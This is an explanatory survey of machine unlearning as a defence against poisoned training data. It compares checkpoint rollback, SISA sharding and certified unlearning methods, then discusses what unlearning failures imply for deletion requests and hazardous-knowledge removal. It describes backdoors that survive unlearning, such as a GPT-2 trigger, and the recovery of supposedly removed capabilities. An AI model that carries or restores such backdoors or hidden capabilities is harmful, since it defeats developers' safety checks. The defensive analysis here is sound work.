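Developers often save checkpoints of a model's parameters during training. If the owner has a checkpoint from before the first poisoned example, they can load it, remove the poisoned examples from the data and resume training. Removal is exact because no step that produced the final model used a poisoned example. A checkpoint saved after even one poisoned example doesn't give this guarantee, because it already depends on that example.

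This works well when all the poison is in the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model is then a clean checkpoint, and the owner only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Most of the retrained language models in the experiments above started from such a checkpoint. For example, Zhao and colleagues' ten hours of retraining covered only the fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, not its far more expensive pretraining.

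Rolling back to a clean checkpoint is much harder when the poison is in the pretraining data. If a model sees its data once in random order, the first of $K$ poisoned examples arrives on average after a fraction $1/(K+1)$ of the run. With 750 poisoned examples, that is 0.13% of the run. Even with ten, a checkpoint from the halfway point has less than one chance in 1,000 of being clean. A network that trains for many epochs sees every poisoned example in the first epoch, so no later checkpoint is clean.

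The owner is more likely to have a checkpoint from before the poison when the data arrives in a known order. For example, they may add a new source late in pretraining, or update a spam filter every week with recent mail. If the poison came from the new source or from last week's mail, they can go back to the checkpoint saved just before that data was added. They also need a record of which examples the model had seen at each checkpoint.

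### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed a training procedure that makes exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
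3. Within each shard, add the data in slices and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To classify an input, let the models vote.
5. To forget an example, retrain only the model for its shard, starting from the last checkpoint before its slice.

The result is exact when compared with a group of models trained the same way on the retain set, rather than with one model trained on all of it. With five shards, forgetting one example takes about a fifth of the computation of full retraining, and slicing reduces this by up to another third on average.

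The saving disappears when the owner has to remove hundreds of scattered examples. Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of examples to retrain on as

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set, $S$ the number of shards and $K$ the number of examples to remove. Suppose that 750 poisons are spread at random over 50,000 pictures in five shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is $0.8^{750}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-73}$. All five shards are therefore poisoned, with about 150 poisons in each, and the owner has to retrain on all 49,250 clean pictures.

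Dividing each shard into slices doesn't help much either. With 50 slices per shard, the first slice would contain poison in about 95% of shards, and retraining those shards' models would have to start from random parameters.

More shards would help only if there were a great many. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard. At three per shard, by the formula, the owner would already be retraining about 95% of the shards. To leave half of the shards free of 750 random poisons, the owner would need about 1,080 shards, each with only 46 pictures.

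Models trained on small shards are less accurate. In MUBox, Li and colleagues got 83.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five shards, compared with 93.24% for a single model. The owner accepts this loss from the start, even if no one ever poisons the data. When Li and colleagues removed 1,000 ordinary pictures, SISA took 96.5% as long as full retraining.

The loss of accuracy from sharding depends on the task. Bourtoule and colleagues found that with 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on house numbers and shopping records. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions about 16 points less often. When they started from a network already trained on ImageNet and split CIFAR-100 into ten shards, accuracy fell by about 4 points.

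They excluded poisoning from their study because they considered their guarantee far stricter than poison removal requires. But one of their refinements could suit poison removal. An owner who can predict which examples are likely to need removal, such as data from unvetted websites, can put them in the same shard. If all the poison turned out to be there, the owner would retrain only one model out of five, and until then the poison would control only one vote in five. However, the owner has to guess the source correctly before training, and an attacker who knows the arrangement can poison a trusted source.

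### What certified unlearning promises

Certified unlearning allows a small difference from retraining but proves a limit on it. Let $\Theta'$ be the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and $M$ any set of possible models. A method gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if

$$P(\Theta' \in M) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\Theta_R \in M) + \delta$$

and the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. As in the audits above, $\varepsilon$ limits how many times more likely an outcome can become. The second parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions.

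This limits how often a backdoor can survive. Let $M$ be all the models in which the backdoor works, and suppose one retraining run in 1,000 produces such a model by chance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, unlearning can produce one in at most about 2.7 runs per 1,000. The limit holds for any backdoor, including one the owner cannot test for.

The definition doesn't require the model to perform well. Enough random noise makes any two models indistinguishable, so a method could satisfy the definition by replacing the parameters with noise. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) therefore analyses methods that must also produce a model provably close to the best one for the retain set.

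### A Newton step and noise

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, developed a certified method for linear classifiers with a convex loss. Let $w^*$ be the parameters that minimise the loss on all the data, and let $\Delta$ be the removed examples' total gradient there, which the retained examples' gradient cancels. The method makes a single update,

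$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained examples. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This update is called a Newton step.

A Newton step solves the problem of weak directions by dividing the gradient by the curvature. Along the weak input in the linear regression example above, both are tiny, but their ratio equals the whole error, so one step removes it. For squared-error losses, the step gives exactly the retrained model.

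For other losses, such as that of logistic regression, the step leaves a small residual gradient. Guo and colleagues explain why even a tiny residual matters. Suppose only one training example uses a certain input. A model trained without that example gives the input a weight of exactly zero, so if unlearning leaves a weight of 0.001, anyone who sees that weight knows the example was in the training data.

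They hide the residual by adding a random linear term to the loss before training. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its coefficients and $r$ is an upper limit on the length of the residual gradient, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{\sigma}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

The noise has to be added during the original training. An owner who trained the classifier without it can still take the Newton step, but gets no certificate of removal.

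### Why hundreds of deletions are harder than one

The guarantee weakens with every deletion because the residuals add up. In Guo and colleagues' worst-case analysis, if the owner removes examples one at a time, $r$ grows in proportion to the number removed. If the owner removes them all in one step, $r$ grows with the square of that number, because the method uses a single curvature estimate for a much larger change.

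Suppose the noise gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for one deletion. After 750 separate deletions, the worst-case $\varepsilon$ is 7.5, which lets an outcome become about 1,800 times as likely. After one batch of 750, it is over 5,600, which guarantees nothing in practice. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the owner would have had to add 750 times as much noise for separate deletions, or more than 560,000 times as much for a batch.

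Limits computed from the actual data are several orders of magnitude lower. With a million scene photographs, Guo and colleagues could remove more than 10,000 before they had to retrain the model, although preparing for this lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, and retraining took 124 seconds. At that rate, removing 750 photographs one at a time would take six minutes, about three times as long as retraining, so an owner with many poisoned examples would need to remove them in batches.

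Those pictures were ordinary, and poison may use up the allowance faster. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped handwritten digits were much harder to remove than typical ones because they influenced the model more. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed in *Hard to Forget* that poisoned data can slow certified deletion.

The proof covers an attacker's examples if they meet its assumptions, one of which is that no input vector is longer than 1. Gradient-cancelling poisons with unlimited pixel values would exceed that limit unless the owner rescaled every input before training.

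Another approach is to add noise to the finished parameters. The noise then has to hide the largest shift that removing any set of up to $m$ examples could cause. For Gaussian noise, its standard deviation in each parameter is

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

where $s$ is that largest shift. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, every single parameter needs noise of about 4.8 times the shift of the whole model. In a network with 20,000 parameters, the combined noise is nearly 700 times as long as the shift it hides. In a ResNet-18, with about 11 million, it is about 16,000 times as long.

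Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) reduced this noise by using a smaller value of $s$ in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*. Earlier methods set $s$ to the largest shift possible for any dataset, as differential privacy requires. Unlearning only has to hide which examples the owner removed, so the retain set can stay fixed in the calculation. For instance, if the retained values cluster tightly around their median, adding a few extreme values can't move the median far. Heinzler and colleagues proved and measured large reductions for problems such as support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. They left open how to compute the new value of $s$ with less computation than retraining requires.

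On convex problems, certified methods can work well with limited compute. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) reports that its method, which uses gradients from the forget set, reached a lower loss than any competing method in logistic regression on handwritten digits. This held with compute equal to ten epochs of retraining and a forget set of at most a tenth of the data. The researchers measured the models' sensitivity to deletions directly, which an owner usually can't do, and supplied it to the methods that needed it.

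### Certificates for deep networks

A deep network's loss has no single lowest point for a Newton step to approach, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. One extension adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction, which *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a damping term. The certificate for this version requires a smooth loss and knowing the smallest curvature at the best model, which is hard to obtain for a large network. The full Hessian of a ResNet-18 also has more than $10^{14}$ entries, so any practical version has to approximate it.

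Most certified methods for deep networks instead use noisy fine-tuning, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, gave the first version that makes no assumptions about the loss. It first scales the parameters down, if necessary, so that their total length is at most $C_0$. Then it trains on the retain set with

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t) + \xi_t$$

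where $\text{clip}$ shortens any gradient longer than $C_1$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise.

The guarantee comes from comparing two runs of this method, one starting from the poisoned network and one from a retrained network. After the initial scaling, the two networks are at most $2C_0$ apart. Clipping limits how far the gradients can push them apart at each step, weight decay pulls both towards zero, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The certificate therefore compares the unlearned network with a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy steps, not with the retrained network before those steps.

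The required noise doesn't grow with the number of poisons, because the proof covers any starting network of length $C_0$. By contrast, differentially private training must protect all 750 examples together. A combined $\varepsilon$ of 1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0013 per example, and the noise variance grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters, using $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Gradient clipping is the method described above, and model clipping is a variant that limits the length of the parameter vector at every step. The table gives the number of epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy, counting the ordinary training after the noisy steps.

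| Test accuracy | Retraining | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 24 |

Both methods save a smaller share of the epochs at 50% accuracy than at 40%, and even 50% is far below the 90% or more that a ResNet-18 reaches on the same images. With a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on public data and a small trainable network on top, the method reached 85% in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34 and differentially private training never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 50$). The certificate covers the whole model in these tests because the frozen part was never trained on the forget set, so it would not cover a network that had trained all its layers on poison.

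The method may also preserve little of the original network. For one CIFAR-10 run, Koloskova and colleagues report a step size of 0.01, a $\lambda$ of 50, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about 250,000 times the largest noise per step in the main study. By the published formula, weight decay at these settings halves every parameter at each step. After 30 steps, about a billionth of each parameter's original value remains, while the accumulated noise has a norm of about 41. The clipped gradients can have added at most 0.2 to the norm. Ordinary training then starts from a practically random network.

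Accuracy fell almost to zero during those 30 steps, then overtook the retraining baseline within about one epoch. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information survived. Given these settings, it is more likely that the noise happened to give this small network a better starting point than the usual one.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue more generally that a method with this kind of certificate can't guarantee good accuracy in many fewer steps than the fastest way of retraining. The certificate covers any two starting networks, including a random one. If the procedure reaches good accuracy from the trained network in 99% of runs, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ it must do so from a random network in about 97%, and training a random network on the retain set is retraining.

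They also found that noise does more damage in larger networks. When they applied the method to a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They proved that any analysis of this kind requires a minimum amount of noise per step, although a different proof might need less.

Dolgova and Stich divide the parameters into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which makes each disturbance smaller. They also replace the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained and retrained networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new method avoided most of the collapse in accuracy, both for random deletions and for deletions of whole classes.

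The second change makes the certificate depend on the estimated distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that poisons moved a simple model much further than the same number of random examples did. An owner who estimated the distance from random deletions could therefore set it too low, and the certificate would not hold. Measuring the true distance would require the retrained network, and an owner who had that would not need to unlearn.

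### What each option requires

The table compares the options for an owner with a complete list of 750 poisons scattered through 50,000 training examples.

| Option | Guarantee | Cost | Needed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Exact | 98.5% of the original run | Nothing, if the owner keeps the data |
| Checkpoint | Exact if no poison came earlier | Nearly a full run; only the fine-tuning if all the poison is there | Plans to save checkpoints and record the order of the data |
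| SISA, five shards | Exact, compared with a group of models trained the same way | A full run, plus 9.4 points of accuracy in MUBox | Separate shards and models |
| Newton step with noise | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, for convex losses | Seconds per batch, some accuracy, and full retraining if the error grows too large | Noise in the training loss and limits on input size |
| Noisy fine-tuning | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, for any network, with no promise of accuracy | 6% to 50% fewer epochs than retraining in small tests; accuracy collapsed in a larger one | Nothing |
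| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, if the trained and retrained networks are as close as estimated | Less loss of accuracy than noisy fine-tuning; untested on poison | Nothing, but the owner needs a reliable estimate of the distance |

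## What does the failure say about other uses of unlearning?

Developers also want to use unlearning to delete a person's data on request and to remove dangerous knowledge from language models. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time", and they extend this doubt to privacy and to correcting biased models. Their experiments did not include real deletion requests or biased models, so extending the doubt to those uses requires an argument.

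### From measured failures to unmeasured successes

The argument has five steps:

1. Poison has an effect that researchers can measure, such as a backdoor that either works or doesn't.
2. In the experiments, the forget set contains every poisoned example.
3. Retraining shows what the right result looks like.
4. Approximate methods often leave the effect in place even under these conditions.
5. Other uses lack at least one of these conditions, so a similar failure could go unnoticed. A claim of success there deserves less trust unless the test behind it could have detected a failure.

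Bayes' rule shows how much the quality of the test matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{worked} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{failed} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{worked})}{P(\text{failed})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{worked})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{failed})}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks unlearning is equally likely to have worked or failed, and that 95% of properly unlearned models pass the test. A pass raises the auditor's confidence that unlearning worked from 50% to 90% if only 10% of the models where unlearning failed also pass, but to just 51% if 90% of them do.

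The standard membership test in the main study was close to the second case, because it couldn't distinguish the forget set even before unlearning. An auditor who knows that a method left a backdoor in place should be less confident in that method before running any test, but how much less depends on how closely the new task resembles removing poison.

| | Known poison | Deletion request | Hazardous knowledge |
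|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable effect | Attack success, lost accuracy or planted noise | Often none, unless the model repeats the data | Answers to test questions |
| Forget set | Complete by design | Complete only if the developer can find all the person's data | A sample of the relevant texts |
| Right result | What a retrained model does | What a retrained model does | Usually no dangerous answers, whatever a retrained model would do |

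### How far ordinary data resembles poison

In the main study, poisoned images shifted a logistic regression model much further than the same number of random images did. A method that can't undo gradient-matching poisoning might therefore still remove the influence of a typical user's photos.

If a developer claims that a method can remove any chosen training examples, a single kind of poison that survives unlearning refutes that claim. It doesn't refute a narrower claim that the method removes typical users' photographs.

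But some users' data is unusual, and unusual examples can be harder to remove, as Guo and colleagues found with oddly shaped digits. The records of a patient with a rare disease may likewise be harder to remove from a medical model than those of a patient with a common one. A test that averages over randomly chosen people could miss this.

Gaussian poisons are more directly relevant to privacy because nobody optimised them. Apart from the added noise, they are ordinary training examples with correct labels, like the data in a deletion request. But the noise is strong enough to make the pictures unusual, and the tester has an exact record of it, whereas an outsider trying to learn about a user has no such record to work from.

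The trace that remains after unlearning shows that the model still depends on the deleted data, but it doesn't show that anyone could use that trace to reconstruct a picture or learn something about a person.

The trace is also too weak to settle one person's case. Suppose someone planted recorded noise in ten of their photographs, and unlearning left a shift of 0.234 per photograph, as in the main study's example. At a false positive rate of 1%, a test that pooled all ten would detect the trace only about 6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require more than 180 photographs.

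Hayes and colleagues' experiment with invented private details, which their test could still identify after unlearning, comes closer to a real deletion request.

### What an audit of a deletion request can show

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, applies this right to a trained model if personal data can be extracted from it. By that standard, leaving a faint statistical trace of someone's data in a model would not necessarily break the law.

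Suppose a company runs an approximate unlearning method and shows an auditor that a membership inference test now does no better than guessing. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, Shrishak (2025) warns against accepting this as proof of deletion, because a well-developed model resists membership inference anyway, so the test can't show whether unlearning worked. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) commissioned the report but does not necessarily share its views.

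If a test identifies deleted examples much more often than it would in a retrained model, a company hasn't removed their influence. Passing the test doesn't prove that the influence is gone, even if the test could identify the examples before unlearning, because a stronger test such as U-LiRA might still find them.

Inspecting a model's parameters alone can't show which data it learned from either. Shrishak cites research showing that training sets with no examples in common can produce models with similar parameters.

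An auditor can learn more from records of how the company made the model. If the company retrained, the auditor can check that the new training set left out the person's data. If it used an approximate method, the auditor can confirm from the records that the company ran the update, but not that the update worked.

Deletion requests also rarely come with a complete forget set. A person's date of birth may appear on web pages that neither they nor the developer have listed, and a model retrained without the listed pages could still learn it from the unlisted ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) notes that finding a person's data is harder in datasets with no fixed format. The developer may not have kept the data.

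Unlearning methods that use the forget set also create a privacy risk, because they require a company to keep data that someone has asked it to delete (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*). Companies often process deletion requests in batches, so they can hold the data for months, during which hackers could steal it.

Their method, RELOAD, avoids this by saving the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. The company can then delete the person's data immediately and recover its gradient by subtraction:

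$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(F) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(D) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(R)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and each $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum over examples rather than an average. RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step on the forget set, resets the parameters it links most closely to the deleted data, and trains on the retain set until the loss stops improving.

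Newatia and colleagues report that RELOAD produces models that approximate retrained ones, and that it beats several methods that use the forget set directly. RELOAD also repaired models when they had identified only 10% of the corrupted data. These results are evidence against concluding that approximate unlearning fails in general.

The evidence for privacy is weaker. The two key measures were accuracy on the forget set and the success of a membership test, each compared with a retrained model. That comparison is good practice, but the membership test comes from the same 2017 paper that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite for their standard test, so it may have the same weakness.

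### What data protection authorities accept

In guidance from November 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists unlearning as a possible way to meet erasure requests but warns that approximate unlearning "may not entirely eliminate the data's influence". In its example, Jane Doe wants her data deleted from a deep network, but nobody could identify which parameters represent her data, and the same parameters might also represent other people's.

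In the same year, the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, acknowledged that meeting some requests could take disproportionate effort, such as completely retraining a language model. It asked EU lawmakers to consider whether other measures could give people equivalent protection.

The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes retraining as the most effective response. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the system's outputs instead. The CNIL weighs the possible harm to the person against the cost to the developer. A developer can in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model that gives accurate information about public officials. But if an insurance model reveals how much someone received for a claim, its developer must in principle offer a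 solution.

The CNIL also warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to meet requests that they can now refuse. This gives developers a legal reason not to exaggerate how well their methods work, because a company that advertises cheap and reliable unlearning would find it harder to argue that erasing someone's data is disproportionate.

The most demanding wording is in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, from July 2026. The EDPB writes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. On sensitive data, such as health records, it accepts that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can "guarantee deletion". The draft was open for comment until 30 October, so the final wording may differ.

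None of the eight methods in the main study would meet that standard, at least as the researchers ran them. Certified methods come closer, but they allow a small difference from retraining, and the passage doesn't specify whether a guarantee can allow that difference.

Enforcement seems to have concentrated on more basic problems. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations and identified seven recurring problems, none of which concerned trained models. They included missing procedures, poor staff training and data left in backups.

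The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) notes in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters may not be sufficient because they don't remove the data from the model. The ICO asked for evidence in 2024 and received 28 responses, but developers provided no clear and verifiable evidence of practical ways to meet people's requests. The responses about unlearning were mainly theoretical.

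For a company that can't afford to retrain, the realistic alternative to approximate unlearning is a filter that leaves the model unchanged. An approximate method could be an improvement if it makes personal data harder to extract, even if some trace of the data remains. The company could also use both, as long as it doesn't describe the result as complete deletion.

Regular retraining may be a better option. The CNIL allows developers to handle several requests in one retraining run. Developers normally have one month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex cases, and can use filters until the next run. A company that already trains new versions from scratch can leave the deleted data out of the next version at little extra cost.

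### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers, for example, want to remove knowledge from a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can list every text that taught the model this knowledge, so the developer uses a sample of relevant documents as the forget set. Even if a method removed every trace of those documents, the model might have learned the same facts from other documents or be able to work them out.

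The aim is also different, because developers usually want the model to stop giving dangerous answers, whether or not a model retrained without the sample would give them. A retrained model might still know most of the subject, so matching it would be a poor result. Developers may be pleased if unlearning leaves the model worse at the dangerous subject than a retrained model would be, as long as it keeps its other abilities.

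The poisoning experiments therefore can't show that unlearning methods fail at this task, but they do show that a behaviour can survive in a model that performs normally on ordinary tests. This matters here because a determined person may try to bring the knowledge back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recovered most of the capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed.

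Other experiments suggest that the result depends on when the model learned the information. Researchers applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining could not teach the model the remaining answers, so if it got them right more often than chance, it must still have stored them.

After the retraining, the model kept well over half of its original accuracy on three datasets of facts from pretraining, regardless of the unlearning technique.

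A fourth dataset contained random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Unlearning at first seemed to fail here too, but the researchers then found that the dataset listed some names more than once, with different birthdays. After they corrected this and repeated the experiment, they could not recover the birthdays, which suggests that unlearning had removed the information from the parameters.

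This result comes from only one dataset, although it was consistent across several runs. However, the researchers could still recover the birthdays when they taught them to the model by training one set of layers and then ran gradient ascent on other layers. CFk and EUk have a similar weakness, because they leave the early layers unchanged.

Tests that use invented facts may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining, because models learn the invented facts through fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on invented author biographies, and Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on the same benchmark.

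The contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning may apply to poison as well. GPT-2 learned its "Disney" backdoor in fine-tuning and kept it after unlearning, so what a model learns in fine-tuning isn't always easy to remove. If poison from pretraining is even harder to remove, the GPT-2 experiment understates the problem. Testing this would require two models with the same backdoor, one that learned it in pretraining and one in fine-tuning.

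### What a credible claim should report

A developer who claims that unlearning worked should, where possible, compare the unlearned model with several retrained models and report the range across the retrained models. If the full model is too expensive to retrain, the developer can make the comparison on a smaller model of the same kind and acknowledge that the result may not carry over.

The tests should cover several types of poison, since the main study found that a method could repair one kind of damage and leave another. For each type, the report should give the number of targets and the attack success rate before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. A perfect score on only a few targets leaves a lot of doubt. If none of 29 targets still showed the error, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence.

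The developer should also plant examples, such as Gaussian poisons, before training and report the size of the trace before and after unlearning. With more examples, the test can detect a smaller trace. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 with 80% probability, at a false positive rate of 1%, takes about 1,000 examples. Outsiders could plant examples too. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Sommer and colleagues to verify unlearning by planting backdoor triggers in the training data.

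Overall accuracy can hide damage to particular groups. Shrishak notes that some people are more likely than others to request deletion and that the resulting changes harm minority classes more. The report should therefore give accuracy for each relevant group as well as the average.

The compute figure should include the search for good settings and any preparation during the original training. The report should also state whether the developer must keep the data it is supposed to delete.

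Developers who use unlearning on hazardous knowledge usually aren't trying to reproduce a retrained model, so they should state whether they meant to suppress the answers or remove the information. A claim of removal needs evidence that independent testers tried to recover the information and failed.
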